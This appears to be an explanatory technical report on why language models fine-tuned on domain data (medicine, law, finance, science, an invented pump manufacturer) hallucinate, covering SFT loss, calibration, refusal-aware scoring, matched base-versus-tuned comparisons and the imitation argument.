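# Hallucination in language models fine-tuned on domain data, and why no single method fixes it

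## Fine-tuning on domain data and what counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a language model presents as fact. All current models produce some. Fine-tuning on domain data means training a general model further on example answers from one field, such as medicine, law or an organisation's own products. The resulting model often sounds like a specialist and states false things without hedging, sometimes more often than the original model did.

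A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. It writes by picking a token according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process. In pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust its weights, the billions of numbers inside it, so that the tokens that actually come next get higher probability. The model learns grammar and many facts this way, but it does not yet answer questions reliably. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes a pretrained model as a completion machine, and the most likely continuation of a question may be another question.

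In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect prompts, pair each with a target answer, and train the model to reproduce the answers. Many then add reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of answers that people prefer. An organisation that fine-tunes on its own domain data usually runs one more round of SFT, on narrower material. Below, "base model" means the model before the round under discussion. It may be purely pretrained, or it may already follow instructions, in which case the new round can overwrite its tendency to hedge and refuse.

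This report uses an invented example throughout. A manufacturer of industrial pumps fine-tunes an open model on 10,000 customer questions, each paired with the reply its support staff wrote. Some replies need only general engineering knowledge, for example why a pump cavitates. Most depend on facts that appear in no public text, such as the torque for the casing bolts on the P-40, the seal kit that fits units built before a design change, or the meaning of error code E17.

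### What the SFT loss measures

Let x be the customer's question and y₁ to y_T the tokens of the staff's reply. As Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, set it out, standard SFT adjusts the weights θ to minimise the following quantity, averaged over the training examples:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

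The term inside the logarithm is the probability the model assigns to the t-th token of the reply, given the question and the reply so far. A token with probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, one with probability 0.5 adds 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. Some implementations divide the sum by the length of the reply, which mainly changes the weight of long replies.

Suppose the target is "Tighten the P-40 casing bolts to 35 Nm." The base model has processed thousands of maintenance manuals, so the phrasing adds little to the loss. If the model spreads its probability evenly over fifty plausible torques, "35" adds 3.9 to the loss, and much of the correction applies to that token. Xie and colleagues describe the target at each position as one-hot, with probability 1 for the token in the data and 0 for everything else in the vocabulary. Training therefore raises the probability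 of "35" and lowers the probability of "40" and of any wording that would have led to "see the manual".

The loss measures only how much probability the model assigns to the target reply, not whether the reply is true or whether the model had any grounds for it. The support engineer who wrote "35" had a drawing to work from, but the model didn't. Its loss at a given probability is the same whether that probability reflects something learned in pretraining or an even spread of guesses. Even a sensible alternative such as "I don't have the torque for that pump" increases the loss, because any probability the model assigns to it is taken from the target.

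Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stick to What You Know* that a factual training example both shows the model how to answer and requires the facts in the answer. A model can learn how to answer from all 10,000 replies but have the facts for only some of them, which makes fabrication possible.

### Three errors under one name

Once in service, the pump model can make errors that have little in common. One is fabrication, where the model invents an answer it never had. For example, a customer asks for the torque on the P-55, which none of the 10,000 replies mentions, and the model answers "42 Nm". Another is factual forgetting. When asked for the SI unit of dynamic viscosity, the base model correctly answered the pascal-second, but the fine-tuned model answers the newton-metre. A third is unfaithfulness to a supplied document. The company pastes the right manual page into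 the prompt, and the model writes 53 Nm when the page gives 35. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a passage places the source of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, but the model's summary gives it as "mountain ranges".

Researchers count different errors as hallucinations. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, count only forgetting, meaning wrong answers to questions the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, define hallucination as inconsistency with the training data or the prompt, and treat errors about the world as a separate problem of factuality. In their example, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. By late 2024 that answer was wrong, but they don't count it as a hallucination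 because it was consistent with the training data. Huang and colleagues include falsehoods about the world, unfaithfulness to the prompt and logical contradictions within an answer. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, use a similarly broad definition that covers content that is false, logically contradictory or made up without a reliable basis.

Applied to the pump model, three of these definitions give different verdicts on the same outputs:

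| Output of the pump model | Kaplan and colleagues | Bang and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented torque for the P-55 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong unit of viscosity, right before fine-tuning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 53 Nm, with a manual page in the prompt that says 35 | No | Yes | Yes |
| A torque faithful to the staff's reply, which the company has since revised | No | No | Yes |

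Rates from different columns are not comparable. A method that eliminated forgetting would score perfectly in the first column, but the model would still give the P-55 customer the same invented number.

*Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues, 2026) scored scientific paragraphs separately for unverifiable claims, overclaiming and invented citations. Across 15,000 outputs from six models, most correlations between these measures were close to zero, so a model that rarely invents references may still get the science wrong.

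### Knowledge, calibration and refusal

Whether an answer is a fabrication depends on what information the model had. Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from its weights alone. Closed-book question answering, in which the model is given no documents, tests this knowledge. Researchers can't read it directly from the weights, so they estimate it by asking the same question repeatedly and counting correct answers, as the SLiCK method does with varied prompts. A fact is therefore known or unknown relative to a particular model. The P-40 torque, for example, is unknown to the base model but may be known to the fine-tuned one. Becker and colleagues add that parametric knowledge can include false beliefs, so a model may recall something consistently and still be wrong.

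A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a weather forecaster whose 70% forecasts of rain are followed by rain about 70% of the time. The paper argues that pretraining tends to produce calibration. If scaling the model's more confident probabilities up or down would lower the loss, training has not yet reached a minimum, and further training will remove the mismatch. The paper also reproduces OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

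The evidence is divided on whether calibration survives SFT, even though SFT uses the same kind of loss as pretraining. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), the pretrained version of Mistral-7B and a version with SFT alone were better calibrated than a third version trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. *BaseCal* (2026), however, reviews findings that instruction tuning also produces systematic overconfidence. The amount of training seems to matter too. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) followed models over ten passes through their fine-tuning data, and one measure of how well confidence scores track correctness fell by as much as 0.290 between one pass and the next. The loss can at best calibrate a model to the kind of data it trains on, and the pump company's customers will ask about things the 10,000 replies don't cover. The company would have to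 measure its own model's calibration at the checkpoint it plans to use.

Good calibration does not prevent fabrication. A model that gives each of fifty torque values a 2% chance may be perfectly calibrated, but any value it outputs will probably be wrong. To avoid fabricating, the model has to abstain by answering "I don't know". The opposite fault is over-refusal, which means abstaining on a question the model could have answered correctly.

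A line in the prompt can make a model abstain more often. In *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) used four prompts to make models more or less cautious on a set of short factual questions. They computed a Refusal Index, the rank correlation between a model's probability of refusing a question and its probability of getting it wrong. Between the least and most cautious runs, refusals rose steeply and a common combined score fell by 0.54 on their normalised scale, averaged over five models. The Refusal Index rose by only 0.07 on average, though it changed by 0.42 for Gemma-3-12B. For most of these models, then, the prompt changed how often they refused but had little effect on how well they identified the questions they would get wrong.

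### Scoring short answers

The simplest test of a short answer is exact match, in which a program standardizes case and punctuation and checks whether the output equals one of the accepted answers. The test is easy to run and repeatable, but fine-tuning can distort the score for reasons unrelated to facts. In *Knowing but Not Saying*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on medical exam questions whose target answers included explanations. The model's exact match on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, then dropped from 65.03% to 43.95%. They examined 300 questions that were marked right before fine-tuning and wrong after, and found that most of the apparent loss in that sample was a change in how the model phrased its answers. Format or verbosity explained 77.3% of the 300, and putting four worked examples in the prompt recovered 90.0%. Some of the remaining errors were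 real.

A second language model can judge the answers instead, which allows for differences in wording. Bang and colleagues did this and found that their judge correctly assessed whether an answer was right in 95.56% of cases. They measured three rates separately: how often a model refuses, how often it is wrong when it answers, and how often it is right over all questions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 83.09% of their questions and was wrong on 48.37% of the rest, while GPT-4o refused 4.13% and was wrong on 45.15% of the rest. The two models had similar error rates when they answered, but GPT-4o answered 52.59% of all the questions correctly and the Llama model 8.73%. GPT-4o also gave wrong answers to about 43% of all the questions, compared with only about 8% for the Llama model.

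*AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual recall across many fields, uses another denominator for "hallucination rate". It divides the number of wrong answers by the number of questions the model failed to get right, which also includes refusals and a smaller number of other responses. GPT-5 at high effort had 39% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 81%, while Claude 4.5 Haiku had 16% and 26%. Recalculated per attempted answer, as Bang and colleagues do it, the two rates are nearly equal, at roughly 56% and 58%.

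Plain accuracy rewards guessing because it gives "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deducting t/(1−t) points for each error. Answering then has a positive expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds t. At t = 0.9, the penalty is nine points, which may be about right for an incorrect bolt torque.

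### Scoring long answers

A paragraph can be half true, so a single verdict on it is of little use. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, split a text into atomic facts, short statements with one piece of information each, and check every one against a named source. For a response y with atomic facts A_y and a source C, the score is

$$f(y) = \frac{\text{number of facts in } A_y \text{ that } C \text{ supports}}{|A_y|}$$

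and the model's FActScore is the average over the prompts it responds to. On biographies checked against Wikipedia, the ChatGPT of 2023 scored 58.3%, with abstentions on 14.2% of the prompts left out of the average. The score measures precision only, as Min and colleagues say themselves: a model can raise it by writing less or by abstaining on hard cases. Bang and colleagues therefore add a recall term that compares the number of supported claims with a fixed quota, 32 in their tests.

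The procedure assumes that no one would dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, keeps all three assumptions. The second is a problem for the pump company, because a wrong torque matters more than a wrong paint colour. The choice of source matters too. Abu Ahmad and colleagues ran OpenFActScore against survey papers and a similar tool against web search results, and the two scores correlated at only 0.22. In their pilot study, such tools agreed only modestly with expert judgement. Wikipedia is useless as a source for the pump company, so the check has to use the company's own manuals.

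How a metric scores refusals can decide the result. Becker and colleagues use a variant of FActScore that treats each refusal as fully supported, so a model that refused everything would score 100. One of their methods, Recall Rewrite, removes from the training answers any claim the base model cannot recall. On 500 biography prompts it scored 76.4, against 34.1 for standard SFT, but it refused 252 prompts while standard SFT refused 4. Those 252 refusals account for 50.4 of its 76.4 points. In the answers the models gave, 56.2% of Recall Rewrite's claims were supported, against 36.0% for standard SFT. This smaller gap still somewhat overstates the improvement, because Recall Rewrite refused mostly on people about whom standard SFT produced false claims. It also produced about half as many supported claims, 2,561 against 5,061. Becker and colleagues warn against reading the higher score as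 better factual writing at equal coverage.

The mix of test questions has a similar effect. *MARO* (2026), a study of question answering over Korean policy reports, compared several systems on 100 questions, ten of which had no answer in the documents. On the 90 answerable questions, two of the systems scored about 0.10 higher than a more cautious system. Over all 100, they scored slightly lower than it did, because its clean refusals on the other ten earned full credit. The uncertainty intervals for both differences included zero. Still, adding ten unanswerable questions reversed the order, so the pump company's test set should contain about the same share of unanswerable questions as its customers send.

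## How domain-tuned models compare with the models they were built from

To learn how fine-tuning changed its model, the pump company has to ask that model and the base model it was built from the same questions, and score their answers the same way. Comparing the pump model with a different general model would mix the effect of fine-tuning with differences in size, age and earlier training.

In most of the matched pairs that researchers have tested, domain tuning lowered factual reliability or left it about the same. Some pairs showed no measurable change, while in one finance experiment the share of summaries with an invented currency figure rose from 5.4% to 82.5%. A few domain models did better than their base models.

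### Seven scientific models and their bases

Abu Ahmad and colleagues ran the broadest matched comparison, which covers science. Their benchmark, SciFactCheck, has 2,500 concepts, 500 from each of five fields: engineering; life sciences; physical sciences and mathematics; social and behavioural sciences; and arts and humanities. Most came from survey papers with more than 100 citations, and the humanities concepts came from an encyclopedia of philosophy. For each concept, they asked a model to write a 200-word paragraph of factual claims and then to give references supporting it. They tested 18 models, 14 of which form seven matched pairs.

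To measure unverifiable claims, they used OpenFActScore, with each concept's survey paper or encyclopedia article as the source. For three of the pairs, they also used VeriScore, which relies on web searches. To measure invented citations, they wrote a metric called CiteVal, which looks up each reference in a registry of scholarly publications. CiteVal combines the share of references that exist with a quota of five valid references per paragraph, so a model can't score well by giving only one safe reference. No direct measure of overclaiming exists, so they used two stand-ins: the average log-probability of the model's tokens and a 1-to-6 rating of how assertive the wording is.

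Each cell below gives the base model's mean score followed by the tuned model's. A higher score means better support, more valid references, more internal confidence or more assertive wording.

| Base and tuned model | Claim support | Valid references | Log-probability per token | Assertiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, SciLitLLM-7B | 0.652 → 0.598 | 0.250 → 0.212 | −0.116 → −0.173 | 4.782 → 4.747 |
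| Qwen2.5-14B, SciLitLLM-14B | 0.667 → 0.604 | 0.323 → 0.278 | −0.114 → −0.105 | 4.807 → 4.791 |
| Qwen3-8B, S1-Base-8B | 0.671 → 0.605 | 0.274 → 0.164 | −0.097 → −0.141 | 4.850 → 4.912 |
| Qwen3-32B, S1-Base-32B | 0.660 → 0.608 | 0.373 → 0.231 | −0.149 → −0.108 | 4.833 → 4.853 |
| Tulu-2-7B, SciTulu-7B | 0.627 → 0.632 | 0.059 → 0.013 | −0.166 → −0.228 | 4.765 → 4.821 |
| Tulu-2-70B, SciTulu-70B | 0.656 → 0.655 | 0.300 → 0.177 | −0.205 → −0.169 | 4.793 → 4.802 |
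| Llama-3.1-8B, OpenScholar-8B | 0.650 → 0.628 | 0.400 → 0.327 | −0.360 → −0.374 | 4.787 → 4.793 |

The tuned model had a lower reference score than its base in all seven pairs. Claim support fell by 0.05 to 0.07 in the four Qwen pairs, by 0.02 for OpenScholar, and hardly at all in the two Tulu pairs. SciTulu-70B would have seemed as reliable as its base if only its claims had been checked, although its reference score fell from 0.300 to 0.177. On VeriScore, OpenScholar scored higher than its base (0.629 against 0.604), probably because its developers designed it to work with retrieved papers. SciLitLLM-7B scored lower (0.549 against 0.594), and SciTulu-70B scored nearly the same (0.653 against 0.662).

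Some of the fall in reference scores comes from models giving fewer references rather than inventing more. Tulu-2-70B gave an average of 5.1 references per paragraph, and SciTulu-70B gave 2.1. Under CiteVal's quota, a model that gives two references, both real, scores 0.57. The 7B Tulu models often copied the two example references from the prompt, which left almost nothing to score. The Qwen2.5-14B pair is a cleaner test because both models gave about the same number of references (5.7 and 5.5). The score still fell from 0.323 to 0.278.

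Across all the open models, the scientific ones did worse than the general ones by about 0.15 of a standard deviation on claim support and 0.22 on references. These effects are modest, and with 2,500 prompts per model, even a tiny difference is statistically significant.

The paper's abstract reports degraded reliability "across all hallucination types and scientific domains", which is a stronger claim than the results for the model pairs support. Those results better fit the paper's conclusion, which states only that scientific fine-tuning did not improve reliability overall.

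The automatic metrics for claims also agreed poorly with human judgment. Two annotators per field judged a sample of 958 claims, and Abu Ahmad and colleagues compared their verdicts with the automatic ones using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. VeriScore reached 0.27 and OpenFActScore 0.05. The annotators reached only 0.30 with each other, so part of the problem is that people disagree about what counts as a supported scientific claim. VeriScore's figure may also be inflated, because the annotators worked from the same search snippets that it used. CiteVal did much better, matching a manual check on 90% of 115 references. The evidence on references is therefore stronger than the evidence on claims, provided the comparison accounts for how many references each model gave.

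### Internal confidence and assertive wording

Abu Ahmad and colleagues also report that the scientific models were internally less confident but worded their claims more assertively. For example, S1-Base-8B's average log-probability was −0.141, against −0.097 for its base model, which corresponds to a typical token probability of about 0.87 instead of 0.91. Its assertiveness rating rose from 4.850 to 4.912. They attribute this to the assertive language of scientific papers, which a model can pick up without the knowledge behind it. The pump company's model would write "Tighten to 42 Nm" in the same tone whether 42 was nearly certain or only slightly more probable than 40 or 45.

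On average, the tuned models had lower internal confidence than their bases but were more assertive. Only three of the seven showed both changes in their mean scores: SciTulu-7B, S1-Base-8B and OpenScholar-8B. OpenScholar-8B's increase in assertiveness was tiny and not statistically significant. SciLitLLM-14B was more confident and less assertive than its base. Whether internal confidence rose or fell seems to depend on model size. It fell in all four pairs with 7 or 8 billion weights and rose in all three larger pairs.

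Both measures are also indirect. A low token probability can reflect uncertainty about a fact, but it can also reflect a choice between equally good phrasings. Abu Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has fully established either measure as a test of overclaiming. It is reasonable to check a small tuned model for a mismatch between confidence and tone, but the evidence doesn't show that domain tuning generally produces one.

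### Medical models and the age of their bases

The gap is much larger in medicine. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) compared seven general models with four medical ones. The median share of answers free of hallucination was 76.6% for the general models and 51.3% for the medical ones. Physicians who reviewed the remaining errors traced 64 to 72% of them to faulty reasoning rather than missing knowledge. If that holds more widely, training on more medical facts would not fix most of these errors.

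Kim and colleagues compared recent commercial systems such as OpenAI's o3-mini with medical models such as Meditron and Med-Alpaca, which were built on older, smaller open models. Because the two groups were not matched for size or age, the 25-point gap between them can't be used to estimate the effect of medical fine-tuning.

The age of the base model may matter a great deal, even among models of nearly the same size. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) reports hallucination rates on medical questions for four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. PMC-LLaMA, built on the original Llama, had a rate of 57.3%. Meditron, built on Llama 2, had 55.7%, and BioMistral, built on Mistral-7B, had 44.6%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general model, had 20.8%. The newer the base model, the lower the rate. Without rates for the three older base models, we can't tell whether medical training helped or hurt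 the models built on them.

Two related studies compared medical models with the base models they were built from. Most of the medical models had gone through continued pretraining, which is further next-token training on raw text from the field, such as biomedical papers. Both studies measured accuracy on medical questions with fixed answers, so their results reflect wrong answers but not invented details in free text.

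*Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024) compares seven medical language models with their base models. Its experiments used the best prompt for each model separately, because a prompt that suits one model of a pair can make the other look worse than it is. With three worked examples in the prompt, the medical model was better than its base in 12.1% of comparisons, statistically tied in 49.8% and worse in 38.2%. An extended version, *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, 2024), covers ten models and adds questions about clinical notes, which are closer to what a hospital would want the model to read. On those questions, the medical models were better in 26.7% of comparisons and worse in 56.7%.

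Domain tuning can make a small model much worse. *Biomedical Large Languages Models Seem not to be Superior to Generalist Models* (2024) tested OpenBioLLM, a medical version of Llama 3, on diagnostic case challenges from two medical journals. On cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, OpenBioLLM-8B scored 30%, compared with 64.3% for its base, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The 70B version scored about the same as its base on *JAMA* cases, 66.4% against 65%. Two other medical models in the study, Med42 and JSL-MedMNX, did better than their bases.

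MedGemma, Google's medical version of its open model Gemma 3, also compares well with its base model. Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*, found that it did better than Gemma 3 in every category of medical hallucination they scored. Kim and colleagues also included MedGemma in their comparison, in which the medical models as a group did far worse than the general ones. Whether MedGemma's results favour domain tuning can therefore depend on whether it is compared with its own base model or with a larger commercial system.

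### Finance, law and code

The largest difference between a base model and its fine-tuned version comes from finance. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, Li and Liu (2026) fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct on about 1,000 synthetic examples of financial writing. They then had the base and tuned models summarise 240 passages, 80 of them from real company filings. The base model included an unsupported currency amount in 5.4% of its summaries, compared with 82.5% for the tuned model. When the passage contained no absolute amounts, the base model invented one in 0.8% of cases and the fine-tuned models in 90 to 100%.

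Many of the invented amounts recurred in summaries of unrelated passages, including "USD 3.3 billion" and an operating cash flow of "USD 1011 million". Such stock figures appeared in as many as 37 to 50% of the tuned models' outputs. Li and Liu call this template injection. The pump company would see something similar if 35 Nm were the most common torque in its 10,000 replies and the model began to give it for every pump.

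Li and Liu also tested a popular remedy, teaching the model to handle numbers better. They trained the tuned model further on financial questions and arithmetic, and the rate rose to 90.8% (the figure in the detailed results; the abstract gives 98%). To check whether the extra volume of data caused the increase, they trained another model on 3,500 examples of financial writing alone, and its rate was 64.6%. They attribute the 26.2-point difference to the type of data.

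That difference is probably too large, because the model trained on 3,500 examples often repeated one sentence until its output ran out. This left less room for invented figures and lowered its rate. The jump from 5.4% to 82.5% doesn't depend on this control, but it comes from a single 7B model and one set of synthetic examples, so it shows how bad the outcome can be rather than what to expect on average.

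Other finance models scored much closer to their base models. *The LLM Pro Finance Suite* (2025) compared its tuned models with their bases on questions that came with documents. The tuned models answered in the language of the question more often but were slightly less faithful to the documents. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) tested models on finding errors in financial documents. DianJin-R1-7B, a financial version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, did slightly better than its base, but its F1 score, which penalizes both missed errors and false alarms, was only 15.81%.

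In law, the available comparisons are more encouraging. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) tested models on questions drawn from Thai court decisions and recorded how often they cited provisions that don't exist. When answering from memory, GLM 5.3 Flash had an invented-citation rate of 14.9%, compared with 11.1% for a version with further legal training. OpenThai 2.0 Legal, another model with legal training, had a rate of 19.4%, about the same as the general model Qwen3-8B at 19.2%.

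Hu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used a more targeted method in *Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Improving Factuality in Legal Question Answering*. They trained a model first on example answers and then on pairs of better and worse answers, with repeated rounds that concentrated on hard cases. After this training, a larger share of the statutes the model cited were real, and its legal claims were more truthful.

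Even if domain tuning improves a legal model, the model may still be too unreliable to cite cases from memory. In *LegalCiteBench*, Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026) asked 21 models to supply citations to US court cases without giving them any documents, and the strongest scored below 7 out of 100. A lawyer would have to check every citation from any of these models, so a difference of a few points between them would matter little.

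For code, the evidence comes from comparisons of unmatched models. Models that write code often import software packages that don't exist, which is dangerous because an attacker can publish malicious code under the invented name. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) found that code-specialised models invented packages at an average rate of 30.22% in Python, against 14.64% for general models. The difference was no longer significant without GPT-4o in the general group, and the paper concludes that the two groups probably don't differ meaningfully. General models have since become the more relevant comparison. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) found that five newer ones invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned.

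### What separates the gains from the losses

The effect of fine-tuning seems to depend partly on whether the model has to recall facts or work with text it is given. *Benchmarking large language models for biomedical natural language processing applications and recommendations* (2023) found that open models still needed fine-tuning to compete on biomedical tasks, including extracting information from papers. In *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)*, expert reviewers preferred an 8B medical model to GPT-4o on factuality in 35% of clinical extraction cases, and preferred GPT-4o in 24%. The medical model's developers ran that test, and GPT-4o was not the model it was built from. Still, fine-tuning plausibly helps when the model mainly has to learn which parts of a document to pick out and how to present them.

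Even with the passage in the prompt, Li and Liu's models still invented amounts. *Med-HEAL* (2026) describes a similar fault in BioMistral, which often produced unrelated biomedical knowledge when it was supposed to answer from a patient's discharge notes. The paper attributes this to BioMistral's biomedical training, although long notes also filled most of the model's context window.

The training examples therefore have to teach the behaviour the company wants. Hu and colleagues trained their model directly against poor legal answers, and it cited more real statutes. Li and Liu's arithmetic examples taught their model how to calculate with figures but didn't cover when to leave a figure out. Better arithmetic doesn't help a model that lacks the figures it needs. The pump company could make the same mistake by adding hundreds of unit conversions to its training data in the hope of more reliable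 torque values.

Results also depend on how close the questions are to the training data. In *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (2026), a fine-tuned model reached up to 80% accuracy on questions similar to those it had trained on. It scored 0% on newly introduced entities with uncommon names, and 0% on questions that required more advanced reasoning with the new information. A test set drawn from the same source as the training examples would have shown only the 80%. The pump company would therefore need separate tests for rephrased questions about the P-40 and for questions that combine several facts about a rarely mentioned pump.

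A strong base model has less to gain from domain tuning. *Me-LLaMA* reports that continued pretraining followed by instruction tuning produced a medical model that outperformed its LLaMA base models on most medical text tasks, but those base models were weak by current standards. Jeong suggests that strong general models may already have much of the medical knowledge that further training on public text is meant to add. This applies less to the pump company, whose torques and error codes appear in no public text, but it does apply to the general engineering answers among its 10,000 replies.

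The training recipe probably matters as well, though the evidence doesn't isolate its effect. In SciFactCheck, the four models that lost more than 0.05 in claim support had all gone through continued pretraining on scientific text before SFT. The other three had SFT without that step and lost little or nothing. But the two groups also came from different base families, and Me-LLaMA improved after continued pretraining. Abu Ahmad and colleagues did not control for training method or data mixture, so separating their effects would take experiments that start from one base model and change one thing at a time.

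## How imitation teaches a model to answer without knowing

The training data contains the support engineer's reply about the P-40's casing bolts, but not the drawing the engineer used to write it. SFT therefore trains the model to write what a person with the drawing would write. When a customer asks about a pump whose torque the model never learned, it produces the same kind of reply with an invented torque value.

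Alignment researchers were making this argument by 2021 about behaviour cloning, which means training a model to copy a demonstrator's actions. In 2023 John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg applied the argument to chatbots. If it is right, training a domain-tuned model only on true answers can still teach it to fabricate.

### What the author knew

Let x now stand for the text of a reply, and let h stand for whatever the author could see and the model can't, such as the drawing. Without access to h, the best the model can do is to match the overall distribution of replies:

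$$P(x) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)\,P(h)$$

P(h) is the probability of each possible state of the hidden information, and P(x|h) is the probability that an author with that information would write x. Sampling a reply from P(x) gives the same results as picking an h at random according to P(h) and then writing as if that h were true, though the model doesn't have to carry out these steps. For the pump, the effect is the same as picking one of the many drawings that could exist and answering as confidently as an engineer who is looking at it.

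An engineer without the drawing would have looked for it or asked the customer for the serial number. The training data contains such questions only as often as the engineers lacked information. The model lacks information far more often, but it learns to ask at the engineers' rate.

The model may lack a calculation rather than a fact. Suppose the staff calculate a pump's power consumption with sizing software and paste only the result into their replies. A model trained on those replies has the same inputs as the staff, but it learns to write down a result without doing the calculation.

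Imitation can also teach a model to withhold what it knows. If new support agents answered questions about cavitation with "I'll have to check with engineering", a model fine-tuned on their answers would learn to say the same, even if the base model could explain cavitation. This is usually less dangerous than inventing a torque, but it makes the model look less knowledgeable than it is, and one model can learn both faults.

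In a talk reported by the technology news site The Decoder, Schulman described a model's knowledge as a graph of facts and fine-tuning as learning a function that reads from the graph. In his first example, a training question asks for the genre of *Star Wars* and the graph contains "sci-fi", so the model learns to give answers that are in the graph. In his second, the question asks for the name of the spin-off about Han Solo and "Solo" is not in the graph, so the model learns to answer anyway. Both target answers are correct, so checking the training data for mistakes would not reveal the problem.

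Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, considered what happens when a model is trained to give an answer it doesn't know. The model may memorise that one question and answer, which is harmless but doesn't help with other questions. Or it may generalise, as developers want it to, and learn to make up answers. He limited the argument to questions that the model must answer from its own knowledge. For tasks such as summarising a supplied text, he expected supervised training to work well.

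A reader objected in a comment on the post that OpenAI's tests of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, had found fewer hallucinations after SFT than before it. Those tests don't count against Goldberg's argument, because they measured hallucination on tasks where the model is given a text, and he had excluded such tasks. Another reader made the stronger objection that fine-tuning can add the missing fact to the model, so it no longer has to guess. Imitation also can't be the whole explanation, because it doesn't account for facts that the model loses during fine-tuning, the subject of the next section.

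### A worked example with ten pressure limits

Suppose 1,000 of the pump company's replies each give the maximum working pressure of a different pump. There are ten possible values between 6 and 40 bar, each shared by 100 pumps, and nothing in the question or in the model's pretraining indicates which value belongs to which pump. Every reply is worded "The maximum working pressure is 16 bar," with the pump's own value in place of 16.

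If the model can't tell the pumps apart, it has to use the same probabilities for all of them. Write q(v) for the probability it gives to value v, and treat each value as one token. The average loss on that token is

$$-\frac{1}{10}\sum_{v} \log q(v)$$

This is lowest when every q(v) equals 1/10. Other ways of dividing the probability cost more:

| Where the model puts its probability | Average loss |
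|---|---|
| 10% on each of the ten values | 2.30 |
| 5% on each value, 50% on "check the rating plate" | 3.00 |
| 91% on one value, 1% on each of the others | 4.15 |
| 1% on each value, 90% on "check the rating plate" | 4.61 |

The model minimizes its loss by giving each of the ten values a tenth of the time, so nine in ten of its answers are wrong. Always giving the most probable value wouldn't help, because each value is right for only a tenth of the pumps.

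This model is well calibrated, but the customer sees only "The maximum working pressure is 16 bar", not the 10%. The answer has no hedge because no training target contained one.

Adding hedges to the data would not necessarily fix this. If the staff had written "check the rating plate" in a fifth of the replies, chosen without regard to the pump, the model would minimize its loss by giving that reply a fifth of the time, whatever the pump. Its other answers would be as unreliable as before.

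### Testing the blind guess

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, turned this reasoning into a prediction they could test. They call a training example unfamiliar if it requires knowledge that the pretrained model lacks. The model can't learn a useful link between question and answer for such examples, but it can still lower its loss by finding one set of answer probabilities that does as well as possible across all of them. They call the result a "blind guess". In the notation of the pressure example, it is

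$$q^{*} = \arg\min_{q} \sum_{i \in U} \ell(q, s_i)$$

U is the set of unfamiliar examples, q is a set of answer probabilities, and ℓ is the loss. The term s_i is what training uses to correct the model on example i, which is a target answer in SFT and a reward function in reinforcement learning. The blind guess q* is the q with the lowest total loss, and it doesn't depend on the question. In SFT, it is the distribution of target answers among the unfamiliar examples, so each value in the pressure example gets a probability of 10%. Kang and colleagues predicted that a fine-tuned model would fall back on this distribution whenever a new question was unfamiliar.

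They ran their main experiments on Llama 2 7B. To measure how familiar a question was, they gave the pretrained model a few worked examples and then the question. On TriviaQA, they sampled 12 answers to each training question and counted the question as unfamiliar if more than six were wrong. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, they counted a question as unfamiliar if the model gave the correct letter a probability below about 70%.

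Researchers fine-tuned two models on multiple-choice questions from the MMLU test. In both training sets, the target letters for familiar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. For unfamiliar questions, the targets were spread evenly over the four letters in the first set, but were half B and half C in the second. Both models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities approached 25% for each letter and the second's approached 50% for B and 50% for C. The training sets differed only in their unfamiliar examples, so those examples must have caused the difference in the models' answers to unfamiliar questions.

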